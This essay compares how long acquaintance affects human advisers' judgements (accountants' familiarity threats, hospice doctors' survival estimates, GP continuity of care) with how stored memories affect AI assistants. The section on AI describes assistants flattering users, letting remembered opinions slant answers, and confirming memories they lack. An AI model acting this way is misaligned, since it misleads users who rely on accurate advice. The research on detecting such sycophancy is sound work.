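# What professional advisers' knowledge of their clients teaches about honest personalized AI advice

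## How knowing a client can help or harm advice

Doctors, lawyers, accountants and financial planners often advise the same people for years, and some AI assistants now store past conversations and draw on them in later ones. A client here is anyone who receives advice, such as a patient, an investor, a company or someone using an AI assistant. Familiarity is how long and how closely an adviser has known the client. It is hard to say whether familiarity improves advice, partly because it combines several things.

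Suppose a café owner is considering putting her savings into a second café and wants to know how likely it is to be open in three years. She asks a business consultant she met that morning, the accountant who has done her books for ten years, and an AI assistant that has stored months of her conversations. The consultant has only her figures. The accountant remembers that the first café made most of its profit in two summer months and that she always underestimates wages. He also likes her and bills her every quarter. The assistant's record mixes facts about her with many of her own opinions about how well the second café will do.

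### Information, attachment and dependence

Over ten years, the accountant has learned about his client, become attached to her, and come to depend somewhat on her approval and fees. The obvious benefit is his knowledge, which lets him correct her forecast for the wages she has left out, as the consultant can't. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, treats knowledge of a particular client's business as part of an auditor's competence because an auditor needs it to identify risks. But knowledge also becomes outdated. The board warns of anchoring, the tendency to hold on to early information and give later facts too little weight. An accountant runs that risk if his picture of the café trade dates from his client's first good summer.

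Attachment is an adviser's liking for his client and his wish to see her do well. Dependence is his need to keep her. The two usually grow together, but either can exist without the other. An accountant may retire and keep advising an old client for free because he is fond of her, and another may earn a third of his income from a client he can't stand. IESBA also separates the two. Its "familiarity threat" is the danger that a long or close relationship makes an accountant "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". A financial stake is a "self-interest threat", and pressure from the client is an "intimidation threat". IESBA also lists a "self-review threat", the danger that accountants will fail to judge their own earlier work properly. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the three strands, though long relationships presumably add to it, since they leave the adviser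 with more past advice to defend.

Attachment does not always soften advice. An accountant who cares what happens to a business owner may be more willing to risk an argument with her than a consultant who will never see her again. Alexander and Christakis (2008), in *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts*, expected more contact with a patient to have two opposing influences on a doctor's forecast. It gives the doctor more information about the patient, but also a stronger personal tie that could push the forecast the other way.

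### What the adviser believes and what the adviser says

Information, attachment and dependence can each change what the adviser believes, what the adviser says, or both. Suppose an impartial look at the evidence would put the second café's chances at 40%. The accountant might think of how hard the owner works and honestly conclude that they are 50%. He might believe 40% but tell her 50%. Or he might come to believe 45%, then say 50% when he sees her face. She hears 50% each time and can't tell from the number alone which of these happened.

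The two problems need different remedies. Rules about honesty can stop an accountant who thinks 40% from saying 50%, but they don't help one who sincerely believes the higher figure. That accountant needs better evidence or a colleague to check the estimate. The difference also matters for reading research, because a study of what advisers think may not show what they tell clients. Few studies record both, which is one reason to look closely at those of doctors with patients in hospice care.

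Candour means telling the client the adviser's actual judgement, including the unwelcome part. The accountant is candid if he says, "I'd put it at 40%, and I wouldn't stake your savings on it." Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, a lawyer must give an honest assessment even when the client will dislike it, but may put it "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits". The lawyer may therefore choose the wording with the client's morale in mind, but may not change the judgement. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) notes that lawyers' duty to communicate requires them to pass on material information whether or not the client wants to hear it, and allows them to delay it only in fairly uncommon circumstances. Familiarity can help with delivery, because someone who has known the owner for ten years probably has a better idea of how to tell her.

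Deference is moving a judgement or a message towards what the client wants or believes, without new evidence. The consultant defers if he raises his estimate from 40% to 50% because the owner looks disappointed, but not if he raises it because she produces a signed catering contract, which is new evidence.

An adviser has a conflict of interest when they have a stake that can pull their advice away from the client's good, as when the accountant earns a commission from the bank that would lend the client the money. The National Academies' *Conflict of Interest*, a report on medical research and practice, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on professional judgement. By that definition, the accountant has a conflict as soon as the commission exists, even if the advice is excellent.

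Client capture goes further. An adviser comes to depend on a client so much that he puts the client's wishes ahead of his professional judgement. If the owner's cafés grew into a chain that supplied half the accountant's income, and he began approving forecasts he would have sent back to anyone else, she would have captured him. *Previous and Prospective Career Mobility, Client Capture, and Compromised Professional Judgment* applies the idea to patent lawyers, who must disclose earlier inventions that could block a client's application. In *Unpacking client capture*, Gunz, Gunz and Dinovitzer (2014) warn that clients with a strong hold over their advisers can get worse advice because of it, even if they seem to benefit.

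### The same distinctions in an AI assistant

Sycophancy is deference in an AI model, which agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant is sycophantic if it rates the café plan as doubtful when the owner supplies only the figures, but as sound when she adds that she is sure of it. Agreement and warmth alone are not sycophantic. In the worked examples of *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and gets the answer 6 has received genuine agreement, even if the model adds a compliment. Under the scoring instructions in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a test of assistants with stored memories, a response counts as endorsing a claim only if the claim enters the conclusion, however kind the tone. The lawyers' rule makes a similar distinction between judgement and delivery.

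Personalization is adapting an AI model's answers to stored or inferred facts about the user. An assistant personalizes when it allows for the café's thin winter trade without the owner having to mention it again. To do this across conversations, it needs a memory system, which is software that saves statements from past conversations and adds them to later prompts. In March, the system might save that the owner "earns most of her profit in July and August", then insert it when she asks about the second café in June. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps as extracting short snippets, retrieving the relevant ones, and formatting them into the model's context.

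A snippet can just as easily read "is convinced the new site can't fail". The first snippet is information about the client and ought to affect the forecast, but this one is only her opinion of the matter she is asking about, and it tells the assistant almost nothing about the site. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where such an opinion sways an answer that should not depend on it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) notes that the influence may come from something the user said long ago, with no sign of it in the current question. The owner could ask a neutral question in June and get an answer slanted by her enthusiasm in March. *OP-Bench* (2026) also counts it as sycophancy when the assistant confirms a memory it doesn't have. The owner might mention a rent freeze they supposedly discussed last spring, and the assistant might go along with it although its store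 has no record of that discussion.

It is harder to separate what a model believes from what it says than it is with an accountant. Researchers can't ask a model for its private opinion and trust the reply, so they look for indirect signs. *BrokenMath* (2025) is a benchmark that asks models to prove false theorems, which they often try to do. To find out whether they try because they believe the theorems, the researchers asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each one. It tried in 97.7% of cases, and the researchers concluded that it was trying because it had been told to. That seems right, and it counts against a settled belief in the false theorems, but the result would look much the same if the model had no view on them.

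*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) looked inside a model, tracking how strongly it leaned towards the correct answer and towards a user's wrong opinion at each layer of processing. When the prompt contained the opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, and from about layer 19 the user's view dominated. This suggests that the opinion affects more than the final wording. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found something rather different in models playing characters with outdated beliefs. They used truth probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Prompting a model to play the part changed its statements but barely changed that representation, whereas some kinds of further training changed both.

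These results may not conflict, because leaning towards an answer differs from representing it as true, and playing Aristotle differs from hearing from a user who disagrees. But both experiments involved text in the prompt, which is where a memory system puts what it has stored, so it remains unclear whether a remembered opinion changes only an assistant's message or something more like its belief. The answer may also vary by model and by topic. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions, and found that the two had a more unified internal representation in Gemma-3-12B-IT and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

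### Why more knowledge can give worse advice

A standard piece of statistics shows how familiarity can help and harm at once. Imagine an adviser who estimates the café's chances many times over, from slightly different evidence each time. Any single error has two parts: the distance from that estimate to the adviser's own average, and the distance from the average to the truth. Square the error, take the mean over all the estimates, and the cross term drops out, because the distances from the average cancel. What remains is

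mean squared error = variance + bias²

Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average, and its square root is the standard error. Bias is how far that average lies from the truth. Roughly speaking, information about the client should reduce variance, while attachment and dependence are likely to add bias. The table gives invented numbers for three advisers, in percentage points, assuming the café's true chance of survival is 40%.

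| Adviser | Standard error | Bias | Variance + bias² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 10 | 0 | 100 + 0 | 100 |
| Adviser who knows the client | 6 | 5 | 36 + 25 | 61 |
| Attached adviser | 5 | 10 | 25 + 100 | 125 |

The stranger's estimates are right on average, but any single one is often some way off. The adviser who knows the client averages 45%, which is too hopeful, but still does better than the stranger because the estimates vary much less. The attached adviser's estimates vary least, yet this adviser does worst. If the owner asked the attached adviser again a month later, she would get much the same answer and could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

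With a standard error of 6, familiarity reduces the total error until the bias reaches 8 points, where the total (36 + 64) equals the stranger's 100. Suppose the middle adviser, whose belief is 5 points too high, adds another 5 when speaking to the owner. The error in the belief is still 61, but the error in what she hears is 36 + 100, or 136, which is worse than the stranger's. A researcher who recorded this adviser's private estimates could correctly conclude that familiarity made them more accurate, while one who recorded the conversations could correctly conclude that it made the spoken advice less accurate.

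Squared error is a simplification. It treats an estimate that is too high as no worse than one that is equally too low, and someone about to risk her savings would probably disagree. But the main lesson doesn't depend on that. Whether familiarity makes advice better or worse overall depends on how much scatter the information removes and how much bias comes with it. Reasoning alone can't settle this, so researchers have to measure both in each profession and for each kind of question.

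Knowing a user can also help or harm an AI assistant's advice. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that models tended to agree more readily when they had context from a user's real conversations. Bensal and colleagues found that stored statements could turn right answers into wrong ones, but that correct statements could also turn wrong answers into right ones.

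Human professions are a useful comparison because their members have long worked with this tension, and some have left records that researchers can check against what happened. The comparison is weakest on the adviser's dependence on the client. An AI model has no fees to lose, but its developer may have trained it on users' approval, in which case it could be inclined to please the user from the first conversation, before it has stored anything.

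## Doctors estimating how long patients they know will live

In 1996, researchers in Chicago interviewed doctors who were sending patients to hospice, a form of care that aims to keep dying people comfortable. They asked how long each doctor thought the patient had to live, and what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on an answer. They also recorded how long the doctor had known the patient. Once they learned when the patient died, they could compare the two answers with each other and with how long the patient lived. Three papers use these interviews. The first paper's published figures don't show that attachment makes doctors too hopeful, though readers often take it as evidence of that.

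### How far off the estimates were

Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, followed patients who entered five outpatient hospice programmes over 130 consecutive days. They telephoned the referring doctor for a four-minute interview whenever a hospice reported a new patient. They could check 468 predictions, from 343 doctors, against a date of death. The doctors had known their patients for about three years on average (159 weeks), though this varied greatly.

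Half the patients died within 24 days. Christakis and Lamont divided the time each patient lived by the time the doctor had predicted, and called the prediction accurate if the result was between 0.67 and 1.33. If a doctor predicted 60 days, for example, the prediction was accurate if the patient died between about day 40 and day 80, too optimistic if the patient died earlier, and too pessimistic if the patient died later. By this standard, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic.

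That is a strict test for people this ill, since it counts a prediction of two weeks as too optimistic if the patient dies after nine days. But even when the researchers accepted any prediction from half to double the actual survival time, 34% were accurate and 55% were still too optimistic.

The paper's best-known figure is that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. This is an average of ratios, so a few very early deaths can raise it a lot. A patient who dies on day 2 after a prediction of 60 days contributes a ratio of 30. Comparing medians gives a smaller overestimate. White, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, list the median Chicago prediction as 77 days, roughly three times the median survival.

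Besides being biased, the doctors were poor at telling which patients would live longer. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was just 0.28. In a commentary published with the paper, Colin Murray Parkes wrote that halving all the predictions would have made them only "marginally more accurate".

The doctors gave these estimates to the researchers by telephone, not to the patients. They had no patient to comfort and no obvious reason to distort their answers, so the estimates are reasonably good evidence of what they believed.

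### What happened when doctors had known patients longer

I.M. Matters' *Discussing prognosis* (2011) reports a talk in which David Ross Russell, a family physician, said that the doctors who know a patient best overestimate survival most consistently. He thought this was because doctors who become invested in their patients want to believe they will live longer. Julia Smith had given much the same explanation in another commentary on Christakis and Lamont, writing that doctors grow attached to patients they have known for a long time and hate to admit that death is near. Christakis and Lamont had themselves suggested that "disinterested" doctors might predict better because they have less personal investment in the outcome.

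Attachment may well have this effect, but the paper's figure for long relationships suggests the opposite. Christakis and Lamont used a regression that adjusted for the patient's age, diagnosis and condition, the doctor's experience, and several other factors. For each additional year that a doctor had known a patient, the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction rather than an accurate one rose by 12% (odds ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.22). The whole group had 81 pessimistic predictions and 92 accurate ones, which gives odds of 0.88. One more year would raise those odds to about 0.99, and five more years to about 1.55.

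Christakis and Lamont give the 12% as an example of a broader finding, that errors became more likely as relationships lengthened. Optimistic errors may therefore have become more common too, but the printed article gives no figure for them. It is safe to cite the result as showing only that longer relationships went with less accurate predictions, as Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) do in *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*. Hoesseini, Offerman and colleagues (2020), in *Physicians' clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, also describe it correctly, but they then immediately discuss optimism as a way of keeping up hope, and a reader could easily mistake the two for the same finding.

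It isn't clear why a long relationship would make a doctor too gloomy. Perhaps a doctor who remembers a patient in good health finds the decline more alarming than a stranger would. Or perhaps patients with long-standing doctors tend to have illnesses whose course is harder to predict, in ways the regression didn't capture. The study can't separate these explanations because it collected only one doctor's estimate for each patient, so a familiar doctor's estimate can't be compared with a stranger's for the same person.

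Doctors who had examined the patient more recently were not more accurate. On average, doctors who were too pessimistic had examined the patient 7.5 days earlier, those who were too optimistic 13.8 days earlier, and those who were accurate 19.5 days earlier. In the regression, the odds of a pessimistic rather than an accurate prediction fell by 3% with each extra day since the last examination (odds ratio 0.97; 0.94 to 0.99). One explanation is that doctors examine patients when something has gone wrong, and that some of those patients then live longer than they seemed likely to. This is more likely than that seeing a patient makes a doctor's judgment worse.

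Later research is inconclusive. White and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Gwilliam and colleagues, which found that how long a clinician had known the patient made no difference to accuracy. In that study, nurses who had assessed the patient within the past 24 hours were more accurate than those who hadn't.

In the Chicago study, doctors' experience had a clearer effect than their familiarity with the patient. Compared with their colleagues, the quarter of doctors who had practised longest had 63% lower odds of making an optimistic rather than an accurate prediction, and 78% lower odds of making a pessimistic one. Having seen many patients seems to have helped more than knowing the one in question, which makes sense if the task is largely to compare a patient with others in a similar state. The doctors who described themselves as optimists, about three-quarters of the total, were no more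 prone to error than the rest. In *The Bad News First*, Christakis (2007) suggested that overconfidence, and not only affection for patients, may cause the overestimates.

### What doctors would tell a patient who insisted

*Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (Lamont and Christakis, 2001) examines the second question, what doctors would tell their patients. It covers only the cancer patients, with usable answers for 300 of them. The doctors answered this question about two minutes after saying what they believed, with 20 other questions in between. The table shows how the two answers compared and how long the doctors had known the patients. The odds ratios are for each additional ten weeks of acquaintance, adjusted for other characteristics, with frank answers as the baseline.

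| What the doctor would tell the patient | Patients | Median weeks known | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate the doctor believed | 111 (37%) | 32 | baseline |
| No estimate | 68 (22.7%) | 39 | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02) |
| A longer estimate | 85 (28.3%) | 78 | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02) |
| A shorter estimate | 36 (12%) | 52 | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.03) |

In 40.3% of cases, doctors would have given patients an estimate that differed from their own, and 70.2% of those estimates were more optimistic. The typical optimistic estimate was 31 days longer than the doctor's own, and about a quarter were longer by 60 days or more.

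Even so, most of the error came from what doctors believed, not from what they chose to tell patients. The median survival they predicted privately was 75 days, the median they would have communicated was 90, and the actual median was 26. Even if every doctor had been fully candid, the median estimate would have been nearly three times the actual median. Of the 64 days between the communicated and actual medians, about 49 came from the doctors' beliefs and 15 from the change in the message. This split is rough because the 90-day figure leaves out patients who would have received no estimate. Asch, in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, a commentary on an earlier article by the same researchers, calls forming the estimate foreseeing and communicating it foretelling.

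If knowing a patient longer makes doctors less frank, the effect in this study is small and doesn't favour optimism. Doctors who would give a rosier figure had known their patients for a median of 78 weeks, against 32 for those who would be frank, but most of this difference disappears after adjustment. The adjusted odds ratio for a rosier answer is 1.01 for every ten weeks, so an extra 46 weeks would raise the odds by only about 5%, and the confidence interval extends down to no effect. The ratio for a gloomier answer is the same.

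Doctors' confidence and experience mattered more. Doctors with less than 50% confidence in their own estimate had over four times the odds of withholding it rather than sharing it frankly. The most experienced doctors had nearly three times the odds of withholding theirs, even though they were also the most accurate. Lamont and Christakis suggest that these doctors may have learned to distrust predictions, or may have picked up the habit of saying little when they trained in the 1950s and 1960s.

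Doctors also shaded their answers upwards when the prognosis was worse. The patients who would have heard a more optimistic figure had the shortest expected survival, an average of 81 days, compared with 117 for those who would have heard the doctor's actual estimate. Forgetfulness could explain some of this, because a doctor who gives an unusually low first answer and then forgets it will tend to give a higher one the second time. But forgetting alone wouldn't easily explain why more than twice as many answers moved up as moved down.

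The larger weakness is that the conversation was imaginary. No patient was insisting, and a doctor might be vaguer, kinder or blunter at a real bedside than on the telephone. The patients had also already agreed to hospice, so they knew something about their prospects. Lamont and Christakis suspect that doctors are even less often frank with patients who haven't reached that point.

Doctors' reports of their ordinary practice fit the pattern. In *Attitude and Self-reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists*, Christakis and Iwashyna (1998) surveyed 697 American specialists in internal medicine. About 75% said they sometimes found it helpful to shade a prognosis towards the positive, and 35.5% towards the negative. The doctors also seemed to defer to patients' own views mainly when those views were hopeful. While 63.5% generally reinforced patients' optimism,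 only 5.4% generally reinforced their pessimism.

A patient's hopes may also affect what the clinician believes. Medical Xpress' *The glass half-full* (2019) reports research by Ingersoll and colleagues that linked optimism in hospital patients with advanced cancer to overestimates of survival by their palliative care clinicians. These clinicians work to relieve suffering in serious illness and deal with dying patients every day. The link doesn't show that the patients' optimism caused the overestimates, since clinicians who expect a patient to do well may also make the patient more hopeful.

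### A doctor who cares how the patient feels

Alexander and Christakis returned to the Chicago interviews with a model of why a well-meaning doctor might mislead a patient. In the model, the doctor wants what is best for the patient, whose welfare consists of physical health and current feelings about what lies ahead. The doctor can improve those feelings by giving a more favorable forecast.

A simplified version, which is not the paper's own formula, shows how this works. Suppose the doctor believes the patient has *b* days to live and says *s* days. The doctor dislikes misleading the patient, at a cost of (*s* − *b*)², but values the comfort that a longer figure brings, at 2*ks*, where *k* measures how much weight the patient's feelings carry. The doctor then chooses *s* to make 2*ks* − (*s* − *b*)² as large as possible. The answer is

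*s* = *b* + *k*

A doctor who gives no weight to the patient's feelings says exactly what they believe, and one with a *k* of 15 adds 15 days. If attachment increases *k*, doctors who are closer to their patients will give more optimistic forecasts. Alexander and Christakis expected attachment to make private estimates more optimistic too, but less so, because telling someone bad news is more painful than thinking it.

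The results supported the second expectation. Doctors predicted an average of 106.6 days in private and 116.1 days when they imagined telling the patient, while patients survived an average of 62.2 days. Contrary to the expectation about closeness, Alexander and Christakis found no clear effect of how long the doctor had known the patient. They examined three kinds of forecast: the private number, the number the doctor would tell the patient, and a set of probabilities that the patient would be alive on various dates. For all three, the estimated effect of time since the first meeting was close to zero and smaller than its standard error. The number of recent contacts also made no significant difference.

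The paper gives the average length of the relationship as 159 days, while the 2000 paper gives it as 159 weeks. One of the units is probably a mistake. The unit affects how to interpret the size of the effect, but not whether the effect is statistically significant, because changing the unit rescales the estimate and its standard error by the same factor.

A more serious reason for caution is that the paper's figures for bias seem inconsistent. Alexander and Christakis summarize the doctors' bias with an asymmetry parameter. In the simplest form of their formula, this equals the share of patients who died sooner than predicted. That share must be at least 63% in this group, but the paper reports a parameter of 0.22 for the single-number predictions. The regressions use individual scores from a different formula, so they may not have the same problem. But they suggest that cancer patients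 received *less* biased forecasts, whereas the 2000 paper found that cancer patients were the most likely to receive overly optimistic ones. Adjusting for other characteristics might explain the difference, or something might be wrong with the scores.

Even if the scores are sound, finding no effect of familiarity doesn't rule out an effect of attachment, because the better information that comes with a long relationship could offset it. The attachment theory is still plausible, but the study people most often cite for it doesn't support it.

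### Asking for probabilities instead of one number

The Chicago doctors look much worse than the doctors in SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients. In their commentary *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn analysed SUPPORT's estimates for 1,757 patients with advanced cancer. The 484 doctors had estimated each patient's chances of surviving two months and six months. Their average estimates were almost identical to the proportions who survived. When the doctors disagreed with a statistical model, they were about as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

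Zhong and Lynn suggest several reasons for the contrast. Hospice patients are so close to death that an error of even a few days is proportionally large. Hospital patients may be easier to judge. And doctors may be better at estimating how likely someone is to be alive on a given date than how long they will live.

A doctor's estimate of survival can be right on average and still be too optimistic for most patients. Imagine a patient with a three in four chance of dying in about two weeks and a one in four chance of living for a year. The average survival for such patients is about 14 weeks. A doctor who answers "14 weeks" has the average right, but under the Chicago study's scoring will have made an optimistic error three times out of four. This may explain some of the optimism in that study, but not all of it, because the average prediction was also far above the average survival. A doctor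 who gives probabilities instead can describe both possibilities.

The SUPPORT result has its own weakness, because an average can be right even when the individual estimates are useless. If doctors randomly gave half their patients an 80% chance of surviving and the other half a 20% chance, and half of all the patients survived, the average estimate would be exactly right. Researchers therefore also need to know whether patients with higher estimates live longer.

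Stone and colleagues tested both in 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales. On average, the doctors gave patients a 58.2% chance of surviving 30 days, and 60.3% did. At 60 days the figures were 43.1% and 43.2%. The estimates for individuals were also informative, though far from perfect. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with survival counted as 1 and death as 0, so lower is better. The doctors scored 0.169 at 30 days, while giving every patient the same 60.3% chance would have scored about 0.24.

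When the same doctors had to pick the period in which a patient would die, mostly a week or two wide, they were right only 32% of the time, and they identified just 94 of the 251 patients who died within a week. Picking the right period is harder than giving a probability, and the two scoring methods measure different things, so this comparison doesn't show that probabilities turn bad forecasters into good ones. White and colleagues found only four studies that used probabilities, and cautiously concluded that these tended to be more accurate.

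Another approach is to ask doctors about a group of similar patients. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists to estimate the survival times that 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would reach, which gives a worst case, a typical case and a best case. The estimates for 102 newly referred patients were well calibrated. The question draws the doctor's attention to the group, where experience should help, and away from hopes for one person. The answers also let the doctor be honest with the patient while leaving room for hope.

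Giving estimates as probabilities doesn't always remove bias. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, intensive care doctors and nurses were too pessimistic. Among patients they gave a 60% chance of survival or less, the actual survival rate was about 20 percentage points higher than estimated.

Doctors can also overestimate survival without wishful thinking, by relying on an outdated average. Hoesseini and colleagues collected single-number predictions for 191 patients with incurable head and neck cancer, and found 59% too optimistic and only 18% correct. The median prediction was 20 weeks whether patients died earlier than predicted, about when predicted, or later. The doctors seem to have given many patients much the same figure, close to the five-month average in an earlier study. Median survival in the new group was only about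 three months, and most patients died within 20 weeks, so a doctor who relied on the older average would often have been too optimistic, whatever they felt about the patient.

Doctors are often too optimistic, but the extent varies widely between studies. Of the single-number comparisons White and colleagues collected, thirteen showed overestimates and five showed underestimates. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* summarizes a Japanese study of 2,036 patients that used nearly the same definition of accuracy as the Chicago study. In the Japanese study, 35% of predictions were accurate and 45% were too long, compared with 20% and 63% in Chicago. Broad questions, such as whether a patient will live for more than a year, are easier. In *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, which used urgent care records, 83% of patients whom clinicians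 expected to live for more than a year did so, and 77% of those with a shorter forecast died within the year.

None of this newer work is a good test of how familiarity affects predictions. In the study by Stone and colleagues, about two-thirds of the doctors' predictions were about patients they had known for less than a week, and only 2% were about patients they had known for three months or more. The researchers think that short acquaintance may have contributed to the good results. It might have, but their doctors also differed from those in Chicago in training, setting and the questions they answered, and most specialized in palliative care.

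A long relationship may also tell a doctor little that helps with this forecast. According to *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index*, a 2026 paper, cancer doctors now base their predictions on factors such as the type and stage of the cancer, its molecular profile, the response to treatment, and survival in trials. A doctor who has never met the patient can find most of that in the patient's records. Knowing a patient for years probably helps more with other questions, such as which treatments the patient would be willing to endure, and family doctors' long relationships with patients may have benefits that a survival forecast can't measure.

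Doctors also have to get better estimates across to patients. SUPPORT's doctors were accurate on average, but its cancer patients generally overestimated their survival. Zhong and Lynn say that the study's attempts to inform patients, families and doctors were "utterly ineffectual". They add that patients may not need a precise figure. Those who accepted that they had even a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort to treatment that might extend their lives.

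## Family doctors who see the same patients for years

Knowing the patient matters more in a family doctor's everyday work than in forecasting survival. The doctor benefits from knowing, for example, whether a patient takes her tablets, or whether she would normally mention the kind of pain she is reporting. Researchers call repeated care from the same doctor continuity of care, and many have linked it to longer life. Their studies are the strongest evidence that familiarity is good for clients, although they measure deaths and hospital admissions rather than what doctors tell patients.

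### Continuity and death rates

*Continuity of care with doctors* (Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 22 studies from nine countries. In 18 of them, patients with more continuity had significantly lower death rates. Three found no association and one had mixed results. The studies measured continuity so differently that the reviewers couldn't combine them into one estimate. Ten used the share of a patient's visits that went to the doctor they saw most. One looked at a single weekend in hospital, and another followed patients for up to 17 years. Only nine were specifically about family doctors. "Continuity" in this review therefore often means much less than knowing a patient well.

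All 22 studies were observational, and a patient's health can affect continuity as well as be affected by it. Someone who becomes seriously ill starts seeing specialists and emergency doctors, so a smaller share of their visits goes to their usual doctor. If they then die, low continuity looks harmful when it was only a result of the illness. The opposite bias is also possible, because a worried doctor may see a dying patient more often. In one of the studies, higher continuity was associated with higher mortality when the researchers calculated it from insurance claims, but with lower mortality when they asked patients about it. Only five of the 22 studies measured continuity and counted deaths in separate periods.

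Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality*, avoided much of this problem by counting years instead of visits. Almost everyone in Norway is on the list of a named family doctor. The researchers noted how long 4,552,978 people had been with the same doctor at the start of 2018, then checked who died or went into hospital as an emergency that year. The table gives the odds compared with people in their first year with a doctor.

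| Years with the same doctor | Death, unadjusted | Death, adjusted (95% interval) | Emergency admission, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1.12 | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.98) | 0.88 |
| 4–5 | 1.34 | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) | 0.83 |
| 6–10 | 1.60 | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.91) | 0.80 |
| 11–15 | 1.66 | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.86) | 0.79 |
| Over 15 | 4.03 | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.80) | 0.72 |

Before adjustment, people who had kept their doctor for over 15 years had four times the odds of dying, but they were also much older, averaging 56 against 35. After adjustment for age, sex, education, country of birth, serious illnesses, visits to the doctor, how rural the area was, and several facts about the doctor, their odds were 25% lower. Because the adjustment reverses the result, the finding depends heavily on how good the adjustment is.

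Sandvik and colleagues argue that the steady fall in the odds with each step indicates that continuity is the cause. I think this is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a settled life could produce the same pattern.

 

A patient can keep a doctor for 15 years only if both stay in the same area. People often move after losing a job or a marriage, or in old age, when failing health means they need to live nearer to relatives. The researchers had no data on smoking or income, and their index of serious illness leaves out psychiatric conditions. They also excluded the 748,058 people who changed doctor during 2018. Someone who died in March had less time to change than someone who lived until December, so the exclusion probably removed a larger share of the survivors than of the people who died. If new patients are the most likely to change again, this would make their death rate look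 too high.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, a later review, concludes with moderate certainty that better continuity probably reduces premature deaths by 10% to 15%. It draws on four studies with 5.6 million patients, but about four-fifths of those patients come from the study by Sandvik and colleagues. Another of the four, *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality* (Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad, 2021), covers 757,873 Norwegians aged 60 to 90. Mortality was 8.3% lower for each rise of 0.2 in the share of visits that went to the usual doctor, but Hetlevik and colleagues argue that this common measure may overstate the benefit.

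Results also change with the definition of continuity. Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality and continuity of care*, followed 51,717 Austrians who took diabetes drugs. Continuity with family doctors was not associated with mortality, while continuity across all kinds of doctor was associated with *higher* mortality. In *Primary Health Care Services and Continuity of Care Are Associated With Better Health Outcomes*, older people who saw a family doctor they already knew had a 20% lower risk of an unplanned hospital stay than those who saw a new one. The risk was only 7% lower for those who saw their usual doctor. If familiarity alone explained the lower risk, patients who saw their usual doctor should have had the larger reduction.

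Even so, a modest benefit is plausible. Sandvik and colleagues cite another Norwegian study in which short breaks in a doctor's practice, which the patients hadn't chosen, were followed by more out-of-hours visits and more avoidable admissions. The benefit probably comes from more than written facts, since a Norwegian patient's records usually move with them to a new doctor. It may come from things nobody writes down, or from patients following the advice of someone they trust.

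### What a new doctor notices

Trust and long acquaintance could also delay a diagnosis, even when the doctor is sincere. *Progress with relationship continuity 2012, a British perspective* describes the worry that early reassurance from a trusted doctor might stop a seriously ill patient from coming back. A doctor could also wrongly put a new symptom down to an old complaint or to the patient's personality.

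Ridd, Santos Ferreira and colleagues (2015), in *Patient–doctor continuity and diagnosis of cancer*, looked for such delays in the English medical records of 2,955 patients with breast cancer, 7,394 with colorectal cancer and 8,143 with lung cancer. For each patient, they found the first visit at which a family doctor recorded a possible symptom, then calculated what share of the patient's visits over two years had been to that doctor. Continuity made almost no difference to how long diagnosis took. The only association was for colorectal cancer, where each extra tenth of visits with the same doctor was associated with a 1% longer wait for diagnosis. The researchers estimated the largest resulting delay at about seven days.

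When Ridd and colleagues separated visits before the first symptom from those after it, they found that more continuity beforehand was associated with slightly later diagnosis of colorectal and lung cancer, as one would expect if familiarity dulls attention. More continuity after the first symptom was associated with earlier diagnosis, by up to 14 days for colorectal cancer and 18 for lung cancer. A doctor who sees the same cough three times can more easily notice that it isn't going away. But this second result is hard to interpret, because patients whose diagnosis is delayed have more time to try other doctors, so the delay may itself reduce continuity. Ridd and colleagues advise doctors to be careful about dismissing symptoms in patients they know well, and to follow up mild but suspicious symptoms in person.

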